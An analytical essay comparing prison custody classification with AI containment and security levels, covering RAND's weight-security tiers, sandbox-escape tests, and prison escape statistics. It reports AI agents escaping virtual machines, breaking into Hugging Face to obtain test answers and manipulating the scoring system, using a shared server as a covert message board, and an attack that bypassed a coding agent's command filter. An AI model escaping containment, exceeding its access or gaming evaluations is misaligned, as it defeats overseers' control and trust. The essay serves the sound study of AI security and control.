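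The draft assumes the same attacker as RAND's SL5, but it covers research, software and the data going into and out of the models as well as the weights, and it aims to prevent both sabotage and theft. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make isolation less costly.

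The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Its main requirements are:

- An isolated network for developing, training and internally using models. It can link several sites through encrypted connections but has no connection to outside networks.
- "Weight Enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code runs there, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail.
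- Buildings that follow the US rules for rooms holding secret intelligence, with double-door entrances, shielding against electronic eavesdropping and generally no windows.
- AI chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current chips fall short, and manufacturers must design in the missing features before production.
- Five levels of staff vetting. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected areas at all times.

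These requirements could rule out some current practices. Developers may want to train one model across several distant data centres, but the draft requires any transfer that exceeds an enclave's data limit to travel on encrypted physical storage. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether such training would remain practical. They also doubt that private background checks are good enough without government help.

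### Levels for research secrets

A thief who cannot get the weights might steal the methods for making them. In July 2026 RAND extended its scheme to these methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Such insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

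The new scheme lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same attacker classes. A developer first needs suitable protection for its weights and then adds the insight measures. It can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

Insights are harder to protect than weights in one important respect, because a cap on outgoing data can't stop someone from passing on a secret in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Amateurs scored only 1 for using bribery to get at the weights, but the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes to insights as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Employees can give away an insight at a conference without being bribed.

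The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly require good habits that many companies may already have. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication and move them into isolated offices. This could slow research more than equivalent protection for weights would, because researchers need to talk to each other.

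### How this differs from custody classification

RAND's levels rate the outsiders who might attack. Unlike a prison's scoring form, which rates the inmate, they don't take the model's conduct or abilities into account. In this respect, a developer using them is more like a museum guarding a painting than a prison. The SL5 standard does contain something closer to custody classification, but it applies to staff. The developer assigns every job one of the five vetting levels according to the access it gives.

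A model's protection can become inadequate without any change in the model if attackers improve. RAND measures attackers in people, time and money. If a small group can use AI agents to do work that once took ten professionals, then a $10,000 budget buys more than RAND assumed, and SL2 protects against fewer real attackers. RAND warned in 2024 that some attacks, including tricking employees into giving up passwords, could change very quickly. So a developer should review the model's level when attackers improve as well as when it retrains the model.

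### When the model is the attacker

RAND's five classes contain only human attackers, but some of the defences it recommends would also hinder a model trying to copy itself out. A physical limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever sends the data. At SL4, RAND also recommends testing the network's isolation by placing software near the weights and having it repeatedly try to copy itself and contact the internet. This is also a fair test of the defences against one kind of self-exfiltration.

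Security measures aimed at human motives apply poorly to AI models. Background checks and the threat of prosecution have no obvious equivalent for a model. Two-person approval would also offer little protection if a developer let two copies of the same model approve each other's work, since both might have the same fault.

A capable model does not fit neatly into any of RAND's five classes of attacker. The insider has access but limited skill, while state attackers are highly skilled but must find a way in. An AI agent that writes a company's code could have both an insider's access and a professional team's expertise. Assigning it to the SL3 class because it is an insider could seriously underestimate what it can do.

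Thiergart and colleagues go further than RAND. They treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or exfiltrate itself. They expect defences against states to help substantially against such models, but leave measures specific to them to later versions of the draft. The current draft does keep AI-run experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges. This makes sense because a model could otherwise write and run untested code next to its own weights.

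An agent that leaves its sandbox without its weights falls outside RAND's levels altogether.

### Do written levels measure security or compliance?

Critics argue that written levels measure obedience to rules rather than security. An auditor can check whether a company follows a written policy, but no policy can anticipate every attack, so a company might pass every check and still have its model weights stolen. Managers who find a requirement too expensive may also adopt a cheaper substitute and call it equivalent.

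RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's judgment, not replace it. Each level is defined by the attacker it stops. If a disgruntled employee can steal the weights, the company has not reached SL3, even if it has adopted every listed measure.

The benchmarks also require tests that could show that a company's security claims are wrong. At SL3, the company hires an elite outside team, pays for complicated attacks and gives the team its code and an employee's login. The company fails if the team defeats either of the two layers of defence. At SL4, another team starts at the server holding the weights and looks for ways to get data out.

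This is a good answer at SL3, where a well-paid team can behave much like the real attacker. It is weaker at SL5, because no company can simulate an attack by 1,000 specialists with secret techniques and a billion dollars. Passing a smaller test is only modest evidence, so the developer must rely more on the list of measures and the judgment of the experts who wrote it.

The SL5 draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content designed to corrupt their models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, and they call for more research. Until that research succeeds, a developer could comply fully and still train its model on poisoned data.

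## The case against relying on levels

Capability levels and attacker levels both assume that people can sort AI systems correctly and that the measures at each level will hold. Some security engineers would rather apply the same strict measures to every capable agent. Some AI safety researchers doubt that any enclosure can hold a capable enough system, so they focus on its motives or on slower development. A few writers reject the comparison with prisoners altogether.

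### One strict baseline for every capable agent

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how an engineer at the security company asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer inside a real one that people often use as a sandbox. The agent's first attack used a recently disclosed flaw and crashed the real computer instead of getting the agent out. The engineer still counted it as an escape because a little more work would have made the attack succeed. After the engineer installed every available update, the agent got out through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached that version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the VM software from the newest code. Over about 12 hours, the agent found several previously unknown flaws and combined them to escape a third time.

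Firecracker, a VM system built for security with few features to attack, did better. The agent crashed the machine again but didn't get out, though it might have with more time. The engineer had told the agent to escape, so the test shows what such an agent can do but not what it would do unprompted. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees that an ordinary VM won't contain a capable agent.

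Engineers who hold this view give much the same advice for any capable agent. Trail of Bits would allow it only the network access, passwords and features it needs, monitor what it does, and start each job in a fresh environment. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, attacked a filter that approves or blocks the commands of Anthropic's coding agent, and reported that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the filter blocked the attempt. Rehberger wants every unattended coding agent to run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords within reach. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests sandboxes, agrees.

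CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, points out that a sandbox controls only what an agent can reach. In its example, an agent had permission to use a gym's booking system, but nothing limited whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI wants each permission to depend on who asked for the action and what it affects. When one agent hands work to another, the second should never have wider permissions than the first.

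None of this advice depends on a model's level. Staff use a level to decide how much protection is enough, and a low one gives a busy team a reason to stop there. A low level may also understate the risk of escape. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security expert, who believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable hacking tools, could have broken out as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. If Ptacek is right, a model far below any threshold for weapons or automated research could still get out of a weak sandbox. This is the best argument for a strict baseline, because a team could measure a model's capabilities accurately and still choose containment that is too weak.

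*The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023) uses prison history to argue for a similar position. The drug lord El Chapo ran his cartel from a Mexican prison through people outside, and bribed so many people inside that he eventually escaped. The essay suggests that a powerful AI agent should never have weaker security than that prison, and that an American supermax is a better standard. Somebody must still decide which agents count as powerful, so this rule amounts to a system with two levels.

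Defenders of levels reply that access makes agents useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Safeguards and training have lowered the likelihood, while wider access keeps raising the potential damage. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine, and the company reports that it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic also varies the type of isolation by product, using a full VM for its Cowork assistant and other types for its chat website and for coding on a user's own computer.

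It makes sense to put an agent that can shut down a company's systems under stricter containment than one that only answers questions. But good isolation may be less of a burden than advocates of levels assume. Willison found that Firecracker already isolates the web version of Anthropic's coding agent. Withholding passwords and internet access is probably a greater burden, because it limits the work an agent can do. The two sides could agree on a strict minimum with extra measures above it, though they might still disagree about whether companies would ever add them.

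### The flaw in Vercel Sandbox

Even a strict baseline depends on products that work. In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced that it had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial tool for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw was in the network filter and could let an agent send data to destinations not on its approved list. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule this out, since it seemed to have been there for a long time. According to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately comment. Its own account would be useful, since a security startup has an interest in such findings.

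The flaw is an argument against a uniform baseline as well as against levels. If many companies adopt the same sandbox, one fault exposes all of them at once. Keeping passwords and private data out of the sandbox would still help, because the agent could not leak them.

Hoffman added that everything looked fine from the sandbox's side. This supports Whiteley's (2026) complaint in *The AI escape is a red herring* that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. An inspector therefore learns very little from a containment level that only requires "a sandbox".

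### Early doubts about boxing

Researchers call trying to confine an AI "boxing". Doubts about confining programs are older than modern AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a program could leak data through channels not built for communication. For example, it could make the computer busier in a pattern that another program could observe.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested whether an AI could persuade a person to release it from containment. He played the AI in text conversations with people who had said they would not let it out. The first two released him, and by his own account he won three of five games. He kept the conversations secret, so they are weak evidence about real systems, but they made persuasion a central worry.

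*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats a box as a collection of failsafes. The AI escapes if it gets past all of them before the researchers notice. This view favours using several different barriers and watching them closely. It also makes the people watching part of the box, and an AI may find them easier to get past than the software.

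To try to contain an AI more securely, a developer could run all of it in encrypted form, so that its output would mean nothing until somebody with the key decrypted it. *FHE can't save us* argues that this would take far too much computing power for a powerful AI, even after plausible breakthroughs in hardware. The person with the key would also still have to read the answers, so the AI could still persuade them.

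*Guillotine* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of containment. It proposes a new hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, for models that might threaten humanity by accident or malice. The design assumes that the AI may study the hypervisor and hardware for weaknesses, so the hypervisor must provide kinds of isolation that ordinary VMs lack.

These proposals are easier to apply to an AI that answers occasional questions than to one that does a job. A working agent needs files, software and usually some connection to other computers, and it may use those connections in ways its owner did not expect. When Willison asked Claude to test a sandboxing product in an environment that could not run it, Claude instead ran the tests on the computers of GitHub, a code-hosting service. This was harmless and helped with the task, but it shows that an agent can use a permitted connection to get around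 a limit without breaking into anything.

### Green's argument about shared channels

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) gives a more technical reason for doubt. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, begins with OpenAI's agents, whose only permitted route out was a server that supplied software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and got onto the internet. They also used the server as a shared message board, where they divided up work.

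Each agent had its own sandbox, but agents left each other instructions in the shared package store that changed what the recipients did, so a message from one agent could work like a command to another. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on instructions designed to copy themselves from agent to agent, though nobody had yet seen such an attack outside a laboratory.

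In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green calls these "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer. Here, a piece of text takes over one agent, which then passes it to the next. Green thinks the same could happen outside AI companies, with email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package store and people's personal assistants in place of the test agents. The worm could then spread without any assistant breaking out of a sandbox, because assistants are supposed to read and send messages.

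Suppose each assistant hijacked by such a worm writes to ten others, and one in five obeys. Each hijacked assistant then takes over two more, so the number of newly hijacked assistants doubles at every step. If only one in twenty obeys, each takes over half an assistant on average, and the worm dies out. Defenders therefore need to keep this average below one, which doesn't require making every assistant immune. This may be difficult if most of the assistants are copies of one model, since a message that fools one copy will probably fool many others.

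Green's argument exposes a gap in containment levels, which are mostly assigned to one system at a time. Many weak agents that read each other's messages could be more dangerous than one strong agent working alone. A developer could extend each level's rules to cover connections between agents, including any place where one can leave text for another. That would work inside one company, but would be much harder for assistants from different companies that exchange email.

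Sandboxes might have worked better with more attentive staff. Green reports that one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent's message-board post in late May but did nothing. The company stepped in only in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server. Green's evidence is therefore stronger against sandboxes that nobody watches than against sandboxes in general.

### Better motives or slower development

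Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. In that incident, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. After getting the answers, they studied and manipulated the system that would score them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable within six months, and that those with the same motivations will try their hardest to find new holes. She wants minimum standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat, and rules that apply equally to every company.

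*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat and to acquire resources and internet access, and that started again after each group was wiped out. The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop its development. On that view, better containment at most delays the danger. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay on Schneier's website, also argues that attempts at control are futile, but it calls for policy to turn to defence.

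In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also think extra spending on control will probably achieve more than extra spending on alignment, the effort to give models the right aims. They take some comfort that the public learned about this behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. *AI safety vs security*, a blog post on the incidents, also remarks on how poor the sandboxing was.

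Kapoor and Narayanan do not regard control as a solved problem, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Even an effective method protects nobody if the company does not use it. They propose making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how companies organise safety work.

Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case for the agents of 2026, since ordinary precautions were missing. Their case is less clear for later agents. GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a VM running the newest software, which suggests that ordinary precautions may soon not be enough. But defenders can use the same abilities. Trail of Bits reported the new flaws to the software's maintainers, and faster repairs would have closed some of the holes the agent used. Better motives would also help, but a developer who relied on them alone would need a dependable way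 to check them.

### Objections to the prison comparison

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. One such issue is who made the mistake. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. "Escape" describes these incidents poorly and draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

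Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species and see it as a tool that people can and should control. A prison scores inmates on their record and holds them responsible for their conduct, whereas responsibility for a tool stays with the company that built or used it.

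Containment levels are useful even if the AI is not malicious, however. An engineer can plan for a hostile agent without believing that the AI is one, just as banks build vaults without believing that every customer is a thief. RAND's levels rate human thieves, not the model's character. The objection is more useful as a warning about blame, because a company that describes a failure as an escape may avoid some of the criticism.

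### What the camps disagree about

Four factual questions divide the camps:

- Do levels reduce escapes? Those who defend levels expect them to direct effort to the most dangerous systems. Supporters of a strict baseline expect more failures among systems that a ladder rates as low-risk, because staff guard those less carefully.
- Can anyone place a system accurately? A ladder needs tests that reveal dangerous abilities before an incident does. If a modest model can break out of a common sandbox, or if the danger comes from many agents acting together, a score for a single model may be misleading.
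- Which routes out matter most? If most escapes follow from open connections and ignored warnings, better discipline would prevent many of them. Unknown software flaws call for stronger barriers, while persuasion and messages between agents could defeat even a well-built sandbox.
- Can an escape be undone? Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If developers can usually recover, they can correct a level that was set too low. If they cannot, the case for a strict baseline or slower development is much stronger.

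## Do custody levels prevent prison escapes?

A custody level combines a barrier with a decision about who goes behind it. Prison records are much better evidence about the barrier than about the decision. Few prisoners break out through a wall or a secure fence, and most who escape do so from places with little physical security. But prisons choose who goes to those places, so the records can't show how many escapes that choice prevents.

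### Where prisoners escape from

Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, combined national surveys for 1988 to 1998 with 88 newspaper accounts of escapes. About 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year, and about 3% did so during their sentence. Minimum-security prisons accounted for 88.5% of the escapes. These are rough estimates because American escape records are poor, and the newspaper accounts probably lean towards unusual cases. As Slate's *How Often Do Prisoners Escape* (2001) pointed out, the press covers breakouts from maximum security, while most escapees walk away from lightly supervised community facilities.

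More recent American figures by security level cover only federal convictions. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) examines 1,458 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 for escaping or trying to escape.

| Where they escaped from | Share |
|---|---|
| Halfway house | 89.0% |
| Minimum-security federal prison | 5.6% |
| State or local jail | 1.8% |
| During arrest or transport | 1.2% |
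| Low, medium and high-security federal prisons | 0.9% |
| Medical facilities and other places | 1.5% |

Only one or two of these 1,458 people escaped from high-security prisons. Fifteen faced a longer sentence because they had used or threatened force. If prisons deal with some walkaways themselves instead of prosecuting them, the true share of escapes that are walkaways is even higher.

Prisoners from stricter levels also tend to escape when they are outside the walls. *Inmate Escape Incidents 2005-2009* (Lyons, 2010) counted nine escapes from New York State prisons in five years. Seven were from minimum security or from work outside the fence of a medium-security prison. In England and Wales, nobody escaped from inside a closed prison in the year to March 2026, according to the national prison service, HMPPS (2026). All 14 escapes happened while staff or contractors were escorting prisoners,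 for example to court or hospital. Even under contractor escort, only about one prisoner escaped per 54,000 journeys.

Jeff Mellow, a criminologist at John Jay College, and his colleagues built a database to fill some of the gaps in American escape records. *Escapes From Correctional Custody* describes 503 incidents in 2009, involving 611 inmates and 398 facilities. They found that escapes from jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, were frequent but overlooked. A summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance adds that escapes were typically not violent. Many were opportunistic, and even the planned ones often involved little planning.

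Some of these inmates escaped after bad news, such as a parole denial, a new charge or a transfer to a higher-security prison. A decision to move someone up a level may therefore give them a reason to escape before the move. Mellow and his colleagues recommended more counselling and supervision for inmates after sentencing.

### How much higher is the escape rate in minimum security?

Culp's 88.5% is the share of escapes that were from minimum security, so it has to be compared with the share of prisoners held there. There is no reliable national figure for that second share. Out of every 1,000 prisoners, 14 escape in a year. If a fifth of prisoners were in minimum security, about 12.4 of those escapes would come from the 200 prisoners there, a rate of 6.2%. The other 1.6 would come from the remaining 800, a rate of 0.2%. The rate in minimum security would then be about 31 times as high.

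California's records suggest that the real share of prisoners in minimum security could be well above or below a fifth. In 1998 and 1999 the state sent about 44% of a large group of new inmates to its lowest security level or to community facilities. Ten years later, only 6% of the security reviews for men who had served at least a year were of men living at the lowest level. Minimum-security prisoners would have an escape rate about 10 times that of other prisoners if they made up 44% of American prisoners, and about 120 times if they made up 6%. The multiple is therefore uncertain, but it is large on any plausible assumption.

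### Why this doesn't show that levels work, or that they fail

A prison system that uses open camps accepts some walkaways in return for lower costs and an easier return to ordinary life, so the many escapes from places reserved for trusted prisoners don't by themselves show that classification fails. Even at an escape rate of 6.2% a year, about 94% of minimum-security prisoners stayed, though there was little to stop them from leaving.

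Hardly anyone escapes from the strict custody levels, which supporters might cite as evidence that levels work. The barriers are probably much of the reason. Prisons try to reserve minimum security for the people least likely to escape, yet those people still escape far more often than people in stricter custody. Average prisoners would probably escape from an open camp at an even higher rate.

That supports using fences, but it doesn't show that the scoring form puts the right prisoners behind them. To judge the form, researchers would need to know what share of the prisoners in secure prisons would have escaped from an open camp each year. If the answer is 30%, the form prevents many escapes. If it is 6%, the form does no better than assigning prisoners at random. Prison systems rarely find out, because they don't send their riskiest inmates to open camps as a test.

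Prisons also don't decide where to place people purely on risk. Federal inmates usually go to halfway houses because their release is near, and some have serious records. Two-thirds of the people in the United States Sentencing Commission's study had an earlier conviction for violence, compared with 38% of other US citizens sentenced in federal courts. About a quarter had an earlier conviction for escape. These figures describe only those who left, but they show that prisons don't always judge someone safe before placing them in the least secure setting.

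Definitions also make custody levels harder to compare. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) applies the term "abscond" only to prisoners in open conditions, so every abscond counts against the lowest level of security, no matter how well staff choose who goes there.

Comparing prisoners at the same level avoids some of these problems. In the year to March 2026, English open prisons had 112 absconds per 1,000 prisoners convicted of theft and 41 per 1,000 convicted of robbery. These were the highest rates for any type of offence, though the figure for theft is based on only 27 cases. All these prisoners faced roughly the same lack of barriers, so the difference suggests that some people are much more likely to leave than others. Including that information in a good scoring form could help prevent absconds.

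An AI developer that gives its best-behaved agents the most freedom will face the same difficulty. If most incidents involve those agents, the developer may have misjudged them, or they may have had more opportunities. To tell which, it would need to record what each agent could access and how long it ran, as well as its containment level.

### Escapes fell while the levels stayed in place

Escapes have become much rarer since the 1980s, even in systems that already had custody levels. According to a survey described in Prison Legal News' *Prison Escapes and Killings Down*, 1.93% of American inmates escaped in 1984. Escapes fell from 7,244 in 1990 to 5,793 in 1991, although the prison population grew.

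Slate gives a much higher figure for 1993, when 14,305 state prisoners, almost 2% of the total, escaped or went absent without leave. Slate's count includes people who went absent without leave, and the two surveys may have covered different facilities, so escapes probably did not more than double in two years. Slate's rate also fell, to a little over half of 1% within a few years.

The Ministry of Justice's series for England and Wales goes back to 1995 and separates escapes from absconds. The last row below comes from HMPPS.

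| Year to March | Escapes | Absconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 125 | 956 |
| 2004 | 49 | 1,301 |
| 2010 | 17 | 269 |
| 2020 | 16 | 143 |
| 2025 | 12 | 57 |
| 2026 | 14 | 78 |

Escapes fell by about 90% in three decades. Category A prisoners, whose escape would be the most dangerous, have escaped only twice since the year ending March 1997. England had Categories A to D throughout this period, so the existence of levels can't explain the fall. Prisons may have built better barriers, searched and escorted prisoners more carefully, or become stricter about who went to open prisons, but we can't tell from the totals which of these changes reduced escapes.

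Between 1996 and 2004, escapes fell by more than half while absconds rose by a third, as one would expect if stronger barriers had no effect on people who didn't face any. After 2004, absconds fell even faster than escapes. Open prisons still had few barriers, so absconds probably fell because these prisons held fewer people, chose them better or gave them less reason to leave.

Temporary release comes closer to a test of selection, because the government tightened the rules between 2013 and 2015. Releases fell by 40%, from about 531,000 in the year to March 2014 to 321,000 two years later. Failures, meaning any breach of the conditions, fell by 56%, from 370 to 162. The failure rate therefore dropped from 0.7 to 0.5 per 1,000 releases, as it would if staff had kept back some of the riskier prisoners.

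In 2019 a new policy encouraged prison governors to consider temporary release earlier and more often. In the year to March 2026 there were 925 failures in about 404,000 releases, or 2.3 per 1,000, and only 51 of them were failures to return. Failures had begun to rise before 2019, so the policy is at most part of the reason for the increase. Stricter rules also have a drawback, since a large ministry study linked more temporary release, in suitable cases, to slightly less reoffending.

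Custody levels do not prevent mistaken releases. In the same year, prisons in England and Wales released 192 people by mistake, about twice the number who escaped or absconded. Typical causes are a mislaid warrant or a miscalculated sentence.

### California's experiment with random assignment

The best evidence on how custody levels affect similar people comes from California, which introduced a scoring system in its men's prisons in 1980. In *Inmate Classification*, Berecochea and Gibbs (1991) found that the score was only a weak measure of the risk of misbehaviour. Stricter prisons seemed to affect conduct, but they could not be sure and called for experiments with random assignment.

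California began a large randomized experiment in November 1998, after several embarrassing escapes and complaints in the legislature that the state was paying for more security than many inmates needed. *Conducting a Randomized Field Experiment for the California Department of Corrections* (Berk, 2004) describes it. Over six months, the department scored more than 20,000 new inmates, using the existing form for a randomly chosen half and a revised form for the rest. It then followed each inmate for two years.

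Both forms assigned prisoners to one of four levels. Level I has open dormitories or camps with a light perimeter. Level II has dormitories inside a secure perimeter, Level III mainly has cells, and Level IV has the most secure cells and armed guards both inside and outside.

The revised form was better at predicting misconduct. With the old form, each extra point multiplied an inmate's odds of misconduct by 1.06, so 20 extra points made the odds about 3.2 times as high. With the new form, the multiplier was 1.09, and 20 extra points made the odds about 5.6 times as high.

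Under the new form, fewer people also went to Level I and more went to Level III. The share of inmates with recorded misconduct fell from 34% to 29% in Level I and rose from 48% to 53% in Level III. Berk's explanation is that the more difficult inmates had moved to higher levels. The rates changed without any change in how either level was run. Escape rates by level could change in the same way.

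The experiment randomly assigned scoring forms rather than levels. For 561 men, the old form gave Level I and the new one gave Level III. The form used depended on whether a man's identification number was odd or even, so 297 went to Level I and 264 to Level III essentially by chance. The two groups were alike on average, so any later difference between them would probably be due to where they lived.

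Over the next two years, the share of men who committed misconduct did not differ significantly between the groups. Men rated risky enough for cells on the better form behaved about as well in open dormitories as in cells. This is good evidence that Level III did little to improve their conduct, although a small effect in either direction is still possible.

Gaes and Camp (2009) then found, in *Unintended Consequences*, that the men who had been in Level III were more likely to return to prison after release than similar men who had been in Level I. The prison newspaper San Quentin News puts the difference at 31% in *Recent State Study Criticizes Offender Classification Practice*. Gaes and Camp think that grouping high-risk inmates together can make them more likely to reoffend. They describe their experiment as the only one that had randomly assigned inmates to security levels and measured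 both misconduct and reoffending.

Neither result concerns escapes, and a group of 561 men was far too small to study escapes. In the early 2000s, about one in 10,000 inmates escaped from California's prisons and camps each year. At that rate, the group would have had about 0.1 escapes in two years.

### Comparing inmates on either side of a cut-off

Other researchers have compared inmates whose scores fall just above and just below a cut-off. These inmates are nearly alike but often live at different custody levels. In *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?*, Chen and Shapiro (2007) made this comparison in the federal system and found that harsher conditions did not reduce crime after release and might even increase it, though their estimates were imprecise. Their result agrees with the California experiment.

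Results for misconduct are less consistent, even within California. Berk found that Level IV reduced it, with the odds of misconduct between a twentieth and a tenth of those in Level I for inmates with the same score. That comparison relied on the scores rather than random assignment. About ten years later, five outside academics evaluated the system for the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation. Their *Expert Panel Study of the Inmate Classification Score System* (2011) reports the opposite for inmates near the cut-off between Levels III and IV. Those just above it, in Level IV, behaved worse than those just below it.

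Tahamont (2013), in *Essays on the Effects of Correctional Policies on Prison Misconduct*, used records the department had collected for the panel and found no effect on serious misconduct at that cut-off. At the line between Levels II and III, inmates on the stricter side were 8 percentage points less likely to have a written report of a rule violation. Almost all the difference was in the most minor violations. Tahamont suspects that Level III staff had other priorities and wrote fewer reports, not that inmates broke fewer rules.

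These studies give little reason to think that moving an inmate up one level usually makes him behave better. The effect may depend on the prison and its other inmates. If Tahamont's explanation also applies to AI teams, comparing AI incidents across containment levels could be misleading, because a team busy with serious problems may stop recording small ones.

### Levels or walls?

The California panel also studied escapes from 1999 to 2010, when the state had about 128,000 to 139,000 inmates in Levels II to IV at any time, mostly in prisons with electrified fences. Only 18 of these inmates escaped. Two, both Level II inmates, escaped from behind the walls, and the other 16 escaped from settings such as reception centres, court visits or medical leave. The rate of escape from behind the walls was about one for every 800,000 years that inmates spent at these levels.

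CDCR's *Annual Escape Report* lists 21 escapes from prisons and camps in 2005. Inmates in Levels II to IV averaged only 1.5 escapes a year, so most of the 21 must have come from elsewhere. Escapes from community programmes, which the state counts separately, fell from 1,409 in 1992 to 20 in 2005.

Like the federal system, California rates supervision inside the prison on a separate scale, which it calls "custody designations". Inmates in "Close" custody live in cells under constant supervision, and the state uses this status partly to prevent escapes. The panel concluded that Close custody was unnecessary for that purpose because almost nobody escaped past the electric fences anyway. It advised the department to consider no longer using the designations to mark escape risk.

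This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The inmates thought most likely to escape were under close supervision throughout the period, so there was no test of whether fences alone would hold them. The panel recognised this problem in its work on misconduct. Everyone who met the criteria had to be in Close custody, so there was no proper comparison group, and the panel called for a randomised experiment.

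There is strong evidence that a secure perimeter prevents escapes, but much less evidence about whether the finer distinctions between levels inside it do. Prisoners can still get through a secure perimeter if staff help them. A system with only two levels, fenced and unfenced, might prevent nearly as many escapes as one with four, although prisons also use levels to reduce violence and to decide who can work or live in a dormitory. Prisons would still need the scoring form to decide who can safely live outside the fence, and using it for that decision could prevent the most escapes.

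### A study that would settle it

The panel proposed an experiment on inmates whose scores are a few points above a cut-off. Researchers would randomly move half of them down one level, keep the other half at the higher level, and follow both groups for at least a year, using better measures of behaviour than staff reports. A second experiment could randomly assign men near the line between Levels II and III to cells or dormitories, to separate the effect of the housing from that of the level.

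It would make sense to start an experiment on escapes at the cut-off between Levels I and II, where the fence begins. If the inmates moved down to Level I rarely escaped, the cut-off would be too strict. Repeating the experiment with inmates who had slightly higher scores each time would show where the risk starts to rise. California law already allows pilot studies with up to 10% of the state's inmates, and the 1998 experiment went ahead without open complaints. The public might be less tolerant if an inmate in an experiment walked out of a camp and committed a serious crime.

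Escapes from inside the fence are too rare for this approach. Suppose looser supervision doubled California's rate of such escapes. To expect 20 escapes in the looser group and 10 in the other, researchers would need 8 million inmate-years in each. California's entire Level II to IV prison population would take about 120 years to provide them. Researchers would have to count attempts and discovered plans instead, and assume that these rise and fall with actual escapes.

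AI developers could run this kind of experiment much faster. They can run thousands of identical copies of an agent, randomly assign each one to a stricter or looser sandbox, and count both attempted and successful escapes. Because the copies start out the same, selection could not explain a difference between the groups. If a second barrier around the whole test held, developers could also put an agent they consider dangerous in the looser sandbox, which no prison would do with its riskiest inmates.

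## Can the right level be assigned in advance?

Few prisoners escape from behind a secure fence, so the number of escapes depends largely on which prisoners a prison system houses without one. It has to decide that before it knows who will try to escape. In Canada, staff had placed many of the people who later escaped at a lower security level than a risk assessment recommended. In Arkansas, a scoring system assigned a murderer to the wrong prison, and nobody corrected the mistake for more than five years.

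### Overrides in Canada

The Government of Canada's *Escapes from federal custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (2023) examines 56 escapes, most of them from minimum security. Few were violent, many were unplanned, and police usually caught the person within three days. In almost half the cases, the final decision-makers had overridden the assessment and chosen a lower security level.

How strongly this supports trusting the assessment depends on how common such overrides were among inmates who did not escape. If inmates with overrides made up a fifth of the minimum-security population but accounted for half of the escapes, they were four times as likely to escape as the others. If they made up half of the population too, they were no more likely to escape. In the remaining cases, staff had not gone below the recommended level, so following every assessment would have prevented at most about half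 of the escapes.

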